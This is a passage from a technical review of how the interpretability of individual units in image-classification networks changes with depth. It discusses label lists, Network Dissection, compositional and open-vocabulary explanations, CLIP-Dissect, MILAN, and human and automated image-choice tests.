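These experiments also suggest that a network's architecture can affect how interpretability changes with depth, regardless of the labels used. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in the last hidden layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the network's size or training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the earlier result to both the old architecture and the weak tools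 of the time. Interpretability could therefore fall with depth in one network and stay high in another, even if people described every unit in their own words.

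## The same units scored with different label lists

The most direct way to test how much a label list matters is to keep the units and change the list. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) did this with Network Dissection, labelling the units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. Both image collections are part of Broden, and each has its own names for objects and parts.

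In all, 123 units passed the 0.04 threshold with both collections. The paper's main text says that 60 of them received very different labels, while its appendix puts the number at 69 and lists them. Either way, it is about half. Here are some examples, with the IoU after each label:

| Unit | Label with ADE20k | Label with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus, 0.067 | bus, 0.200 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 |
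| 104 | cradle, 0.081 | bus, 0.112 |
| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | TV monitor, 0.086 |

Unit 257 barely passes the threshold as a tent detector when scored with ADE20k labels, but with Pascal labels it scores seven times the threshold as a bus detector. A researcher who had only ADE20k would consider the unit a doubtful case, while one who had only Pascal might present it as a clear example.

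The 123 units exclude every unit that passed with only one of the two collections. Whether those excluded units count as interpretable depends on the choice of collection, so the comparison probably understates how much that choice matters.

### Names and images changed together

ADE20k and Pascal differ in their images as well as their labels. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

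How much of the images a concept covers affects its scores even when the label's name is the same. With Network Dissection's usual cut-off, a unit marks 0.5% of all pixels whatever the images contain. If buses cover a smaller share $q$ of the pixels, the IoU with "bus" can't exceed $q/0.005$. Even a unit that marks every bus pixel would therefore fail the 0.04 threshold in any collection where buses cover less than 0.02% of the pixels. Common colours have the opposite problem because they cover too many pixels. When buses are rare, a bus unit's cut-off also falls to a level that other things can reach, and the unit may be labelled as one of them.

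Unit 257 may be a case of this. ADE20k does have a name for buses, "autobus", which is the best label for unit 386. For unit 257, "autobus" must have scored no more than 0.042, or it would have beaten "tent". The low score was probably due to too few pictures of the right buses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether such units simply detect two things. They scored each of the 69 units' two labels on the other collection too, and took it as evidence against the idea that for 62 units the other label scored below 0.04. But some of the low scores may come from differences in naming. Nine of the 69 units have "bus" as their Pascal label, and "bus" scores 0.000 on ADE20k for all nine, as one would expect if ADE20k labels buses only as "autobus". Planes and trains also have different names in the two collections. The check is therefore weaker than it looks, because a name that a collection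 doesn't use scores zero whatever the unit detects.

Another of their experiments kept the names fixed and changed only the images. For each of 32 concepts labeled in both collections, they fitted one direction per collection in the layer to separate images with the concept from images without it, much as Net2Vec does for classification. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, and the closest pair, for "ceiling", reached 0.27. Both sets of directions predicted their concepts well. Changing the images can therefore alter the result a lot even when the names stay the same. This doesn't mean that the network has two different concepts of "chair", because quite different directions in a layer with 512 units can predict the same concept.

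### A segmentation model in place of annotators

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) labelled images with a segmentation model instead of having people outline objects in thousands of photographs, which takes a long time. They used the model from *Unified Perceptual Parsing*, trained on ADE20k, and a separate rule that turned pixel values into colour names. This let them score units on held-out Places365 photographs, the kind of image the network under study had learned from.

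Their list has 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, for a total of 1,823 labels (another passage in the paper says 1,825). Most of the parts are not ordinary ones such as "leg". The researchers added four part labels for each object, for the top, bottom, left and right half of the box around it. These make up 1,340 of the parts, leaving about 112 ordinary ones.

The list is longer than Broden's, but only 36 of its 1,823 names (2%) are low-level, compared with at most 8% in Broden. The list has no scenes or textures, although textures were the most common type among the describable units in AlexNet's second layer.

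Bau and colleagues applied it to all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They found that the number of different objects was highest in the last one, conv5_3, and that the number of parts peaked two layers earlier, in conv5_1. These are the counts for the two layers:

| | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 70 |
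| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 | 93 |
| Labels on the list | 335 | 1,452 | 25 | 11 | 1,823 |

Both layers have 512 units and maps of 14 × 14 positions, so layer size and map resolution can't explain why the number of objects nearly doubles. Coverage could still explain part of it, if conv5_1 has more units for things the label list doesn't name. But coverage would have to change a lot over two layers, while the counts for colours and materials barely change. This is fairly good evidence that object detectors become more varied towards the end of the network.

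The totals are less useful for comparing conv5_3 with the early layers. Conv5_3 matches 8 of the 11 colours and 12 of the 25 materials. Because these lists are so short, a layer that detected only colours and materials could match at most 36 different labels, far fewer than conv5_3's 93. The first layers also have far fewer units, which limits their totals with any list.

The eight colours are surprising because AlexNet's conv5 had only one colour detector when scored with Broden. Some of the difference may come from the cut-off, since Bau and colleagues marked the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%. This doubles the highest score that a common colour can get. A unit whose marked pixels all have one colour now fails only if that colour covers more than a quarter of all pixels.

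The segmentation model also makes mistakes. Its average IoU with human annotations is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit that outlined every chair perfectly would still get a mediocre score wherever the model missed the chairs. This penalty is probably larger for objects than for materials, so it disadvantages the late layers, although the make-up of the label list favours them.

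The researchers applied the same model and threshold to a network that generates pictures of kitchens from random numbers. Across its 15 convolutional layers, the number of different objects and parts matched peaked in the middle, at layer5, with 19 objects and 41 parts. So the list doesn't automatically produce a rise towards the last layer. However, a generator runs in the opposite direction from a classifier, so its last layers are the ones next to the pixels. In both networks the layers nearest the pixels match few objects, as we'd expect if those layers lack object detectors, if the list lacks names for what they detect, or both.

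### Joining labels with AND, OR and NOT

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the annotated images but built new labels by joining Broden's concept names into formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their method computes each formula's outline pixel by pixel from the outlines of its parts. OR marks every pixel that belongs to either concept, AND marks only those that belong to both, and AND NOT removes the second concept's pixels from the first. The method then scores the formula with IoU, like any other label.

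There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search starts with the ten best single labels, extends each with every other label in every possible way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" tested the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using ADE20k images and 1,105 concepts. The average IoU was 0.059 with single labels, as in ordinary Network Dissection, and 0.099 with logical formulas of up to ten labels, a rise of 68%. One unit matched the single label "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-label formula that covers tennis courts, baseball fields and other pitches but excludes football fields raised that unit's IoU to 0.17.

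What the formulas describe matters more here than the scores. Mu and Andreas looked through 128 randomly chosen units and sorted them as follows:

| What the unit seems to detect | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern whose labels belong together, such as towers | 50 | 39% |
| A pattern whose labels have no obvious connection | 28 | 22% |
| A narrower version of one concept, such as water that isn't blue | 10 | 8% |
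| At least some unrelated things | 40 | 31% |

The 28 units in the second row are the clearest coverage failures. The researchers' example is a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These objects have little in common except vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. The first row probably includes some coverage failures too, since Broden also has no label for sports fields in general.

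This may also explain some of the odd pairs that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. Their unit 104 is labeled "cradle" with ADE20k and "bus" with Pascal, which are two of the three concepts in the rails formula. It could be a rails unit that was given the closest label in each dataset. The two labels would then look very different even though the unit did the same thing both times.

The 22% figure is rough because the researchers did the sorting themselves with the formulas in front of them, and it is easy to find a theme in a formula with ten names. Still, they looked at late units one by one, and the result suggests that a substantial minority of them detect something people can recognise but Broden has no label for.

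Single labels also hide differences between units. Each label that was used was the best match for 2.6 units on average, and "pool table" was the best match for 15. When units were described with formulas of up to three labels, 97% of the formulas belonged to only one unit. Counts of unique detectors miss these differences, though longer formulas would make units look different even if they weren't.

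### Letting the researcher name anything

Formulas can only recombine names that already have annotations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes this limit with an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which accepts any list of words and assigns one of them to each pixel. A researcher who suspects that a unit detects shop windows can add "shop window" to the list and score the unit against the pixels given that label.

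The researchers split each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for the best formula of up to three labels for each range. The table gives the average IoU for the strongest activations. The fixed-list model is a segmentation model limited to the label names in COCO, a common set of annotated photographs.

| Test | Human outlines | Fixed-list model | Open-vocabulary model |
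|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 network, 512 units, ADE20k | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |
| Places365 network, 50 units, ADE20k with 847 names | 0.098 | 0.071 | 0.103 |
| Bird network, 2,048 units, bird photographs | not available | 0.029 | 0.077 |

In the first row, the open-vocabulary model used the same names as the human annotators and only the outlines changed, so the gain from 0.070 to 0.079 can't come from free naming or better coverage. The gain is also small next to the spread between units, which has a standard deviation of 0.044 for both methods, and La Rosa and Gilpin describe the results as comparable.

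Even so, the two methods agreed on only 56% of the labels for the strongest activations. One unit got the label "CD player" from the human outlines and "video player" from the model's. Labels can differ a great deal even when the names and images stay the same, so the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal on about half of the units isn't all due to the list.

The second row does change the names. It uses an extended version of ADE20k's list with 847 entries, and the score with human outlines is 0.098 instead of 0.070. Most of the improvement seems to come from the longer list. The random sample of 50 units may also have been easier to label, but the fixed-list model, which used the same COCO names in both tests, improved only from 0.065 to 0.071. The added names helped only with the strongest activations. In the four weaker ranges, the score with human outlines changed by no more than 0.001.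 This fits the idea that a late unit responds weakly to general things and strongly to something specific.

The results for the bird network support the same conclusion. The network distinguishes bird species, but COCO has only one label for them all, "bird". With a list of species, colours and body parts, the score more than doubled from 0.029, partly because the segmentation model also changed. When the researchers used an open-vocabulary model with the same training data and underlying network as the fixed-list one, the score was 0.042, about 45% higher than with the COCO labels. They had also refined the bird list after inspecting earlier results, which gave it an advantage over a list written in advance.

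Human ratings didn't match the IoU ranking. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 participants how many of a formula's concepts appeared in the areas that a unit marked. For the bird network, the fixed-list formulas scored 3.83 out of 5 and the open-vocabulary ones 3.32. The researchers think non-experts find it hard to give "bird" a low score when they are looking at a bird.

Oikarinen and colleagues explain why this happens with an example. Suppose a unit responds to pets, and the images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Someone who sees only the three images that activate the unit will accept "animal" as readily as "pet", because both fit all three. IoU is calculated over all six images, so "pet" scores 1.0 and "animal" scores 0.5. Ratings of a unit's top images therefore don't show whether a label is too broad. The AlexNet rater study has the same limitation, so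 some of the labels that people accepted there may have been broader than what the unit detects.

### A longer list can't lose

If the images and existing outlines stay the same, adding labels can never lower a unit's best score. The old best label is still available, and a new one takes its place only by scoring higher. The same is true of longer formulas. The rise from 0.059 to 0.099 in Mu and Andreas's test could have been smaller, but it could not have been a fall. (The open-vocabulary model is an exception. It gives each pixel only one name from a list, so a new name can take pixels away from an old one.)

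More matches therefore don't prove better coverage, because some of them will be accidental. Suppose that each label unrelated to a unit has a 0.05% chance of passing the threshold anyway, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ such labels passes is

$$1-(1-0.0005)^n$$

Suppose each label has a 0.05% chance of matching a unit by accident, independently of the others. The chance that at least one label matches is then about 4% for 90 labels, the number of low-level entries in Broden, 47% for Broden's 1,286 high-level entries, and 59% for the 1,787 objects and parts in the VGG-16 study. The 0.05% is invented, and real labels aren't independent, since a unit that matches "monitor" by accident will probably match "screen" too. But the example shows how a long list of objects can make units look like object detectors even when each label is very unlikely to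 match.

Formulas make the problem much larger. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give an expression for the number of formulas with up to $n$ labels, drawn from a list of $L$ labels and joined with $c$ connectives:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} c^{\,k-1}\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}(L-i)$$

With 1,105 labels, three connectives and a maximum length of three labels, there are about 12 billion possible combinations. Many are duplicates, such as "A OR B" and "B OR A". A search that keeps only the ten best combinations at each step tries about 33,000 per step, which is still thirty times the number of candidates in the plain list.

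An accidental match between a unit and a label can still be systematic. A unit that responds to flat green surfaces will overlap with pool tables in any collection where most pool tables are green. When La Rosa and Gilpin probed the bird-identification network with ADE20k images, one of the best matches for the strongest activations was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, eight times the usual threshold. They call this a hallucination. It may be less strange if the network was first trained on ImageNet, as many bird classifiers are, because ImageNet has a class for pool tables. Without knowing whether it was, it is hard to tell if the label is absurd or correct.

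Also, if the network doesn't represent a concept, adding its name to the label list can only produce false matches. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could learn each Broden concept from the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 classes, where 100% is perfect. Some of the low scores may reflect a shortage of example images.

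Accidental matches alone, however, don't produce a trend with depth. Network Dissection compares units in every layer with the whole list, so a conv1 unit has as many chances of an accidental object label as a conv5 unit does. The 4% and 47% would apply to different layers only in the extreme case where early units could match only low-level labels and late units only high-level ones. A milder version is plausible, because late units mark large patches about the size of an object, while early units mark scattered edges and specks. Accidental overlap with a whole object is therefore probably more common for late units, but it would take an experiment to measure how much more common.

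### Controls that could settle it

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels by attaching each concept's outlines to other images. Every concept would keep its size and frequency but no longer match the picture, so any unit that still passed the threshold would do so by accident. Repeating this for each layer would give a false-match rate to compare with that layer's real count. If 5% of conv1 units and 20% of conv5 units passed with shuffled labels, part of the usual trend would be an artefact of the list and the scoring.

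Shuffling would not reveal the problem with the green pool tables, however, because it also breaks the link between pool tables and green. It would be better to pick the best label on one set of images and report its score on another, especially one from a different collection. If a label won by luck, its score will usually fall on the second set. If it won because pool tables are green, its score will fall if the new ones are blue. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend keeping the two sets separate for this reason. They also found that IoU passes two basic tests of a scoring rule, in which the score must change when one randomly deletes half of a concept's labels or adds wrong ones. Passing them means that IoU penalises labels that are too narrow or too broad, but one of a thousand labels can still get the highest score by luck.

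Bau and colleagues ran a good check of this kind on one unit. Unit 150 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. They then used its peak activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes. They had not used these images or class names to choose the label, and the unit was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A unit with a low IoU can evidently still be a real detector. Running the same test on units from every layer would be informative, though ImageNet's classes would suit only units that detect objects.

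Random directions are a third control. Repeating the rotation test with every list in every layer would show where a long list most raises the scores of arbitrary blends of units. Drawing 90 high-level labels at random, scoring the units with those and with the 90 low-level ones, and repeating the draw many times could also remove the difference in length.

There is some indirect evidence that Mu and Andreas's longer formulas don't match units only by chance. The network was more often right on images that activated units with high IoU scores, and this correlation grew stronger as the formulas became longer, reaching 0.31 at length ten. Adding terms that matched by chance should have weakened it. Mu and Andreas also used formulas to predict the network's mistakes. One unit for water that isn't blue contributed to the prediction "swimming hole", and when they made the water in a picture blue,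 the prediction changed to "grotto". The same edit worked on several other networks.

The most direct test of coverage would be to show raters the whole list, but nobody could work reliably through Broden's 1,197 names for each unit. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to tick the concepts present in a photograph. Participants found 72% of those present when they had 8 concepts to choose from, and 57% when they had 32. A test would therefore need a shortlist, perhaps made by comparing each rater's own description with the names on the list.

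### Which layers these studies cover

| Study | What changed | Layers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | names and images | last hidden layer |
| Bau and colleagues (2020) | names, outlines, images and cut-off | all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 |
| Mu and Andreas | names joined into formulas | last convolutional layer |
| La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) | outlines, and in some tests names | last convolutional layer |

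Only the VGG-16 study compares layers. The others show that the choice of labels and images affects results for late units, sometimes strongly, but not whether it affects early layers differently. If a better list raised every layer's score by 40%, the trend across depth would keep its shape. Showing a bias would require scoring an early and a late layer with both lists and finding that one layer's score rose by a larger percentage.

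Newer work has also stayed near the output. Zaigrajew and colleagues searched for missing labels in late layers only. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) examines the 64 units of a single layer. It reports 32 units with confirmed labels when the concepts come from the SUN2012 dataset and 19 when they come from ADE20k. The label list may not explain all of the difference, because the first result is for an InceptionV3 and the second for a ResNet50V2. The standard for confirmation is also generous. A label passes if at least 80% of new images of the concept activate the unit, and one confirmed unit, for snowy mountains, was also active on 53% of the images that showed something else.

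The closest we have to a comparison of two label lists across layers is a pair of separate studies of VGG-16. Zhou and colleagues scored its layers with Broden in 2017, and Bau and colleagues scored them with the segmentation model's list in 2020. The number of object detectors increased towards the last layers in both studies, so that result doesn't depend on Broden's selection of objects or its human-drawn outlines. But both lists consist almost entirely of high-level names, so we can't infer from their agreement how the early layers would compare if a list named what those layers detect.

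## Depth trends measured without annotated labels

Researchers can check the trend with depth by using a list that names what early layers detect, or by doing without annotated labels. For the second approach, they can let a program choose from ordinary English words or test whether people recognise a unit's pattern without naming it. They have tried both, and none of the results rises as steadily with depth as the counts of Broden detectors.

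### Ratings of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions

CLIP-Dissect picks words from a list but needs no annotated images, so the list can be very long. Oikarinen and Weng gave it the 20,000 most common English words and used it to describe units in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They took 50 random units from each of five layers in both networks. Two evaluators judged whether each unit's description matched the ten images that most activated the unit. "Yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. "Maybe" was meant for descriptions that fitted about half of the images, or that fitted most of them but were too generic.

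They later ran a larger study on Mechanical Turk, with up to 200 random units per layer and three raters for each unit. These raters scored their agreement with the description from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5.

| Layer | ResNet-18, two evaluators | ResNet-50, two evaluators | ResNet-18, crowd | ResNet-50, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| layer1 | 0.635 | 0.670 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
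| layer2 | 0.635 | 0.550 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| layer3 | 0.410 | 0.640 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| layer4 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

In these networks, conv1 is the first convolutional layer, and layer1 to layer4 are the outputs of four successive groups of layers. The output units come right after layer4.

Oikarinen and Weng concluded that very early and very late layers are the easiest to describe. The high score for conv1 is the best supported part of this result, because both networks have only 64 units in conv1, and the first study rated most of them and the second rated them all. The recovery in layer4 is clear for ResNet-18 but not for ResNet-50. With 50 units per layer, chance could move a score by roughly 0.1 in either direction, which is more than ResNet-50's rise from 0.640 to 0.695. In the crowd study, ResNet-50's layer4 scores almost the same as its layer1.

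The crowd raters were also lenient. Oikarinen and Weng showed them random words from the list as descriptions of ten units per layer. A random word should almost never fit, so strict raters would have given scores close to 1, but the average was 2.61, compared with 3.57 for CLIP-Dissect's descriptions. The gap between the best and worst layers (about 0.5) is roughly half the gap between CLIP-Dissect and random words. Oikarinen and Weng don't report the random-word score for each layer, so some of the pattern could come from raters being more lenient about some layers than others.

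Broden's labels did worst in the first layer of AlexNet, where people accepted only 37% of them, while CLIP-Dissect's descriptions did best in the first layer of both ResNets. CLIP-Dissect's longer word list may be one reason, but it also scores words differently. It has no activation cut-off that limits the scores of common colours, so it can label a green unit "green", a word that Broden also has. To separate the two explanations, one could run CLIP-Dissect on these layers with only Broden's words and have people rate the results. Oikarinen and Weng report results for CLIP-Dissect with Broden's words only for output units. Their impression from a few random ResNet-50 units was that Network Dissection is good at low-level concepts and fails on concepts missing from its dataset. This is some evidence against a shortage of words in early layers.

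Oikarinen and Weng think many descriptions fail because the unit has no simple function to describe, which could explain the low scores in the middle layers. But their list contains only single words, and no single word describes a unit that responds to fur on one side of a curved boundary. The middle layers could therefore also score low because the list lacks suitable labels for them.

### Zebras instead of stripes

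CLIP-Dissect sometimes labels a pattern as an object that often has it. Oikarinen and Weng show examples from conv1 of a ResNet-152. One unit probably detects stripes but is described as "zebra". Another seems to respond to blue but is described as "underwater", and the people who described that unit made the same mistake. A third unit is active on white backgrounds, which CLIP-Dissect failed to identify. It correctly identified the colour for three other conv1 units, and it identified that a layer1 unit responds to text.

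These errors are understandable because CLIP-Dissect uses only one number per image for each unit. These numbers can show that zebra photographs activate the unit, but not that the activation follows the stripes. CLIP also learned from captions, and people captioning a zebra photograph probably mention the animal, not its stripes.

Raters who see only the top images can't easily catch such errors, so some of the descriptions behind the high conv1 scores may be wrong. In layer1 of the ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect labels unit 38 "snorkeling" and Network Dissection labels it "veined", but it probably just responds to blue and green.

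Looking only at the top images is also a problem in late layers. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from further down the ranking for some of the units with the best-fitting descriptions. The descriptions matched the top 0.1% of images quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to them. Colour descriptions stayed accurate further down the ranking than descriptions of objects and scenes. Part of the reason is that ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of each class, or 0.1% of the total, so even a perfect detector of one class must have other things in its top 1%. Still, ten top images are a poorer guide to the full range of a late unit's responses than to that of a colour unit.

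### MILAN: descriptions without a list

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, went further and removed the word list. They asked people to describe the image regions that most activated units in several networks, then trained a program, MILAN, on these descriptions to write its own for units nobody had described.

A model trained this way could give every unit a safe description such as "objects". Like CLIP-Dissect, MILAN discourages this by lowering the score of descriptions that would fit many units. CLIP-Dissect gets the probabilities it needs for this from CLIP, whereas MILAN has to train its own models to estimate them.

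The human descriptions show that late layers also have units for simple features that Broden doesn't name. In a random sample of units, people described one in conv5 of a Places-trained AlexNet as "horizontal lines" and one in layer3 of an ImageNet-trained ResNet as "curvatures of different objects". MILAN's descriptions of the same units were "diagonal lines" and "the edges of objects". Adding lines and curves to Broden would therefore provide labels for some late units as well as early ones, but these few examples can't show which layers would gain more labeled units.

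MILAN can write any description, but its descriptions aren't necessarily rich or accurate. They contain about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600 in the human descriptions, so its vocabulary in practice is about as small as Broden's. For the ImageNet output units, its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.279 to the class names, slightly below Network Dissection's 0.295. When Oikarinen and Weng guessed an image's class from one hidden unit's description, they were right for only 2.3% of images with MILAN, compared with 3.4% with Network Dissection and 10.3% with CLIP-Dissect. They also found that MILAN was often too generic. For example, one version described a bus unit as "vehicles". The similarity and class-guessing tests both used units at the end of the network, so they don't show a trend with depth.

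### Choosing between two images

People may recognise a unit's pattern immediately but be unable to describe it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a test that requires no description. It builds on a design that Borowski and others introduced in 2021. The participant sees nine photographs that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Two new photographs, one of each kind, appear between the two sets, and the participant picks the one that activates the unit strongly. Random guessing is right half the time.

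The researchers tested 767 units from nine networks, including GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. For each network, they repeatedly picked a random layer and then a random unit in it, so that wide layers didn't dominate the sample. Thirty people responded to each unit. Average accuracy was around 80% for every network.

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a layer's depth and people's accuracy on its units. Most networks had no substantial correlation. The exceptions were a ResNet and a vision transformer trained the same way as CLIP on 400 million captioned images. In both, people were clearly more accurate on later layers. The same two architectures had much smaller correlations when trained on ImageNet. The trend with depth can therefore change with the training data, even when the test and architecture stay the same and no label list is used.

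Most networks showed no correlation, but their layers may still differ in interpretability. With only 84 or so units per network, spread over many layers, the study could easily miss a modest trend. A rank correlation detects only steady rises or falls, so it could be close to zero if accuracy fell towards the middle of a network and then recovered, as the ratings of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions did. The study also left out the first convolutional layers, where those descriptions scored best.

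The test was also about as easy as it could be. For each unit, the researchers ranked ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs by activation, drew the examples from the top 180, and used the next 20 as test images. In a harder version on two networks, the test images came from around the 99th percentile of activation, and accuracy fell sharply. The researchers concluded that people have a fairly limited understanding of a unit's overall behaviour.

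However, the harder version is unfair to specialised units. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, so for a perfect detector of one dog breed, only about the top 1,300 images would show that breed. The strongly activating test image, taken from near the 99th percentile (about the 12,800th image), would show something else, and the nine examples would be of little help. If late units are more specialised, harder tests will underrate them compared with early ones. Zimmermann and colleagues defend the harder version on the grounds that activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest images, but what the images show can still change as activations gradually fall.

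### An automated score for 835 networks

The human study cost about $12,000, so repeating it for every unit of many networks would be far too expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people, which made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks.

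Call the strongly and weakly activating test images $q^+$ and $q^-$, and the two sets of examples $E^+$ and $E^-$. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a test image and a set of examples. With its terms regrouped, the formula for the probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big(\,[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)] + [s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)]\,\big)\Big)$$

The first bracket is positive if the strongly activating test image looks more like the strongly activating examples than the other test image does. The second makes the same comparison for the weakly activating images. As in Net2Vec, $\sigma$ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the constant $\alpha$, which sets how confident the choice is, to human answers for 5% of the units in the earlier study. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 choices.

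The scores correlate with human accuracy at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across units. The second figure is close to the maximum, because with only about 30 answers per unit, even a perfect score could reach only about 0.82. The researchers also tested the score's predictions on new units. In both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then tested them on 236 people. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on random units, and worse on the low-scoring ones.

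In a preprint of this paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the average score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily, then drops again in the last tenth. Later layers score higher overall. The rank correlation between score and depth is 0.81 for convolutional layers and between 0.77 and 0.92 for three other layer types, but zero for a fifth. As in the human study, the researchers left out the first and last layers of each network.

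These correlations make the trend look stronger than it is in a typical network. The researchers calculated them by sorting the layers by depth into 30 groups and averaging each group over hundreds of networks, which removes most of the variation between individual networks and layers. The group averages all lie between about 0.76 and 0.90. A rise this small could go unnoticed in a sample of 84 units, so the human study's result for most networks doesn't contradict the trend.

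Width may explain part of the rise, since wider layers also scored higher on average and convolutional networks usually have more units per layer towards the end. The researchers warn that depth could explain the effect of width, but the reverse is equally possible. Comparing layers of equal width at different depths would help to separate the two effects.

The similarity program could introduce its own depth bias. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had already tried to automate the image-choice test using LPIPS, an older similarity measure. LPIPS predicted people's choices more accurately for early layers, so they limited the rest of their analysis to an early layer. DreamSim may not have this problem, but the correlation of 0.80 pools units from all depths and could hide a layer where DreamSim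 does worse than people.

As with Broden detectors, a high score doesn't mean that a unit has learned anything. Zimmermann and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet-50 scores well above chance. Scores rose steeply during the first pass through the training images, slightly more in later layers than in earlier ones, so training contributed to the difference between layers in this network.

### Answering by elimination

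People can also pass the image-choice test without understanding what activates the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which show almost nothing about what activates the unit. If people relied only on the strong examples, their accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50%. It was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because people could still reject the test image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

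The new baselines affect comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on the vision transformer. The new baselines reverse the order, since the transformer's score is about 26 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50's is about 23 points above.

The automated score has the same weakness. If the strongly activating examples are uninformative, the first bracket in the formula is zero on average, but the second can still be positive because it depends only on how much the weakly activating images resemble each other. For example, if a unit responds to fine texture, the images that activate it least will probably be plain and smooth, which makes them easy to recognise.

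This advantage may also vary with depth. Colin and colleagues measured one baseline per network, not one per layer. They found a 6-point difference between networks, and a difference that size between layers would be large compared with the whole range of the automated score's depth curve. Repeating their control test on each layer would show how much of the curve comes from elimination.

### Recognising a pattern and naming it

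Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. In one, participants see examples of what activates a feature, then click where they expect it to be active in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers score the descriptions by how well they match the feature's top images according to CLIP, and by how closely they agree across participants.

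They used these tasks on six vision transformers, with features that sparse autoencoders extracted from many units. Networks whose features were easier to locate also had features that were easier to describe. Ease of locating features had a correlation of 0.84 with how well the descriptions matched the images and 0.82 with how much people's descriptions agreed. Six networks provide only moderate evidence, and a feature can still be easy to point to and hard to name. People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they did, as they were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, which came last for both clicking accuracy and agreement. Asking people whether they understand a unit is therefore a weaker test than asking them to predict something about it.

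Colin and colleagues tested only the last representation in each network, so their results don't give a trend with depth. The same is true of SemanticLens, a toolkit that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. One of its measures, clarity, estimates how easily people can find a common theme in a unit's top images. An image network turns each image into a vector $v_i$ of length 1, and clarity is the average similarity over all pairs:

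$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\left(\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\Big\|^2 - n\right)$$

Clarity is 1 if all $n$ vectors are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In user studies, this kind of measure correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. Dreyer and colleagues report clarity for the last hidden layer of several networks, and found that ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers.

Researchers could easily calculate clarity for every layer, since it needs neither labels nor participants. But the user study for clarity also used units from the last hidden layer, so they would first have to check the measure on units from early layers. For example, a curve detector's top images might show a car wheel, a bowl and a snake. People could see the curve they share, but a network that compares images mainly by the objects in them might give the unit a low score.

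### Comparison with the Broden trend

| Measure | Networks | From early to late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Broden detectors | AlexNet | rises from 10% in conv1 to 26% in conv3 and 39% in conv5 |
| Units that people can describe | AlexNet | falls from 59% in conv1 to 49% in conv2, then rises to 76% in conv5 |
| Ratings of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | highest in conv1, lowest in layer2 or layer3, partial recovery in layer4 |
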